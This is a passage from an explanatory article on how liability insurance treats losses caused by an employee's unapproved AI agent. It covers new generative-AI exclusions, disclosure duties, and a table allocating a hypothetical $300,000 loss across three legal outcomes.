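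*Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Insurance Journal, 2026) describes three optional exclusions introduced in January 2026 by the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard forms for American insurers. One removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI. Another removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and the third applies to a company's products and completed work. In 2025 the insurer W. R. Berkley introduced an "absolute" exclusion for directors' liability, professional liability and fiduciary policies. It extends to a company's policies and procedures on AI, so it could leave a firm without cover against a claim that it failed to enforce its own ban.

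Either of the first two ISO exclusions would threaten cover for the $200,000 loss. Their definition, quoted in Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, covers machine-learning systems that can "create content or responses", including text. As worded, the exclusions apply to injury "arising out of" such a system whether or not the policyholder approved it. A firm could therefore lose cover for a libel claim arising from a tool it had banned.

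The distributor would then have conflicting interests in whether anyone could prove that the agent wrote the sentence. Its claim against the vendor depends on that proof, so the gap in the mail records would hurt it there. The same gap would help it against its insurer, because an insurer that relies on an exclusion normally has to prove that the exclusion applies. The distributor could not honestly hide what it knew, though, since policies require the insured to cooperate with the insurer's investigation.

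It is unclear how many policies contain these exclusions. *What construction companies should know*, by the insurance broker Gallagher, says that the broadest ISO form is beginning to appear on policies. Joe Lam, who helped write the forms, did not know in July how many insurers were using them. Alana McMullin, an insurance lawyer quoted by Insurance Journal, expects rapid adoption but thinks some insurers will hesitate because businesses might buy elsewhere. She also noted that no leading case had yet shown how courts would interpret AI exclusions.

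### How an unapproved agent can affect cover

An insurer might also resist a claim if the distributor had misstated its controls when it applied for cover. In 2022 the insurer Travelers asked an American court to cancel a cyber policy, alleging that the policyholder had overstated its use of multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. The policyholder agreed to the cancellation. If the distributor had said in its application that it prevented staff from using unapproved AI, its open settings would give an insurer a similar argument.

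Under the UK's Insurance Act 2015, a business must disclose what it knows about its risks and what a reasonable search of its information would have revealed. That search could include the list of connected apps, so an agent that had been on the list for eight months would cause more difficulty than Dana's, which ran for one night. If the business failed to disclose a risk, but not deliberately or recklessly, the insurer may reduce the payment in proportion to the premium it missed. For example, an insurer that charged $8,000 but would have charged $10,000 had it known need pay only 80% of the claim.

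Some insurers now offer explicit cover for AI, according to the American law firm Fenwick. A policy that covered only systems the employer had declared would exclude shadow agents, because an employer can't declare an agent it doesn't know about. Employers negotiating such a policy should therefore ask for cover that includes unapproved use by staff.

### Three possible outcomes

Suppose the distributor's deductible (the part of a claim the policyholder pays) is $10,000 on its general liability policy and $25,000 on its cyber policy. Dana has $30,000 in savings. The vendor pays nothing, and no insurer covers the discount.

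In the first outcome, Dana acted within the scope of her employment and neither policy excludes AI. In the second, the facts are the same but the general liability policy excludes AI. In the third, Dana bypassed a block on outside apps to do work that belonged to the accounts department. A court finds that she acted outside the scope of her employment, that the distributor had protected its data properly, and that the discount does not bind the distributor. The victims can then recover only from Dana.

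| Who bears the loss | Within scope, no AI exclusion | Within scope, AI exclusion | Outside scope, careful employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurers | $245,000 | $55,000 | $0 |
| Distributor | $55,000 | $245,000 | $0 |
| Dana | $0 | $0 | $30,000 |
| Vendor | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Victims | $0 | $0 | $270,000 |

In the second outcome, a German court might make Dana bear some of the distributor's $245,000 loss, but probably less than $20,000. An English distributor could try to take all her savings and would still bear at least $215,000 of the loss.
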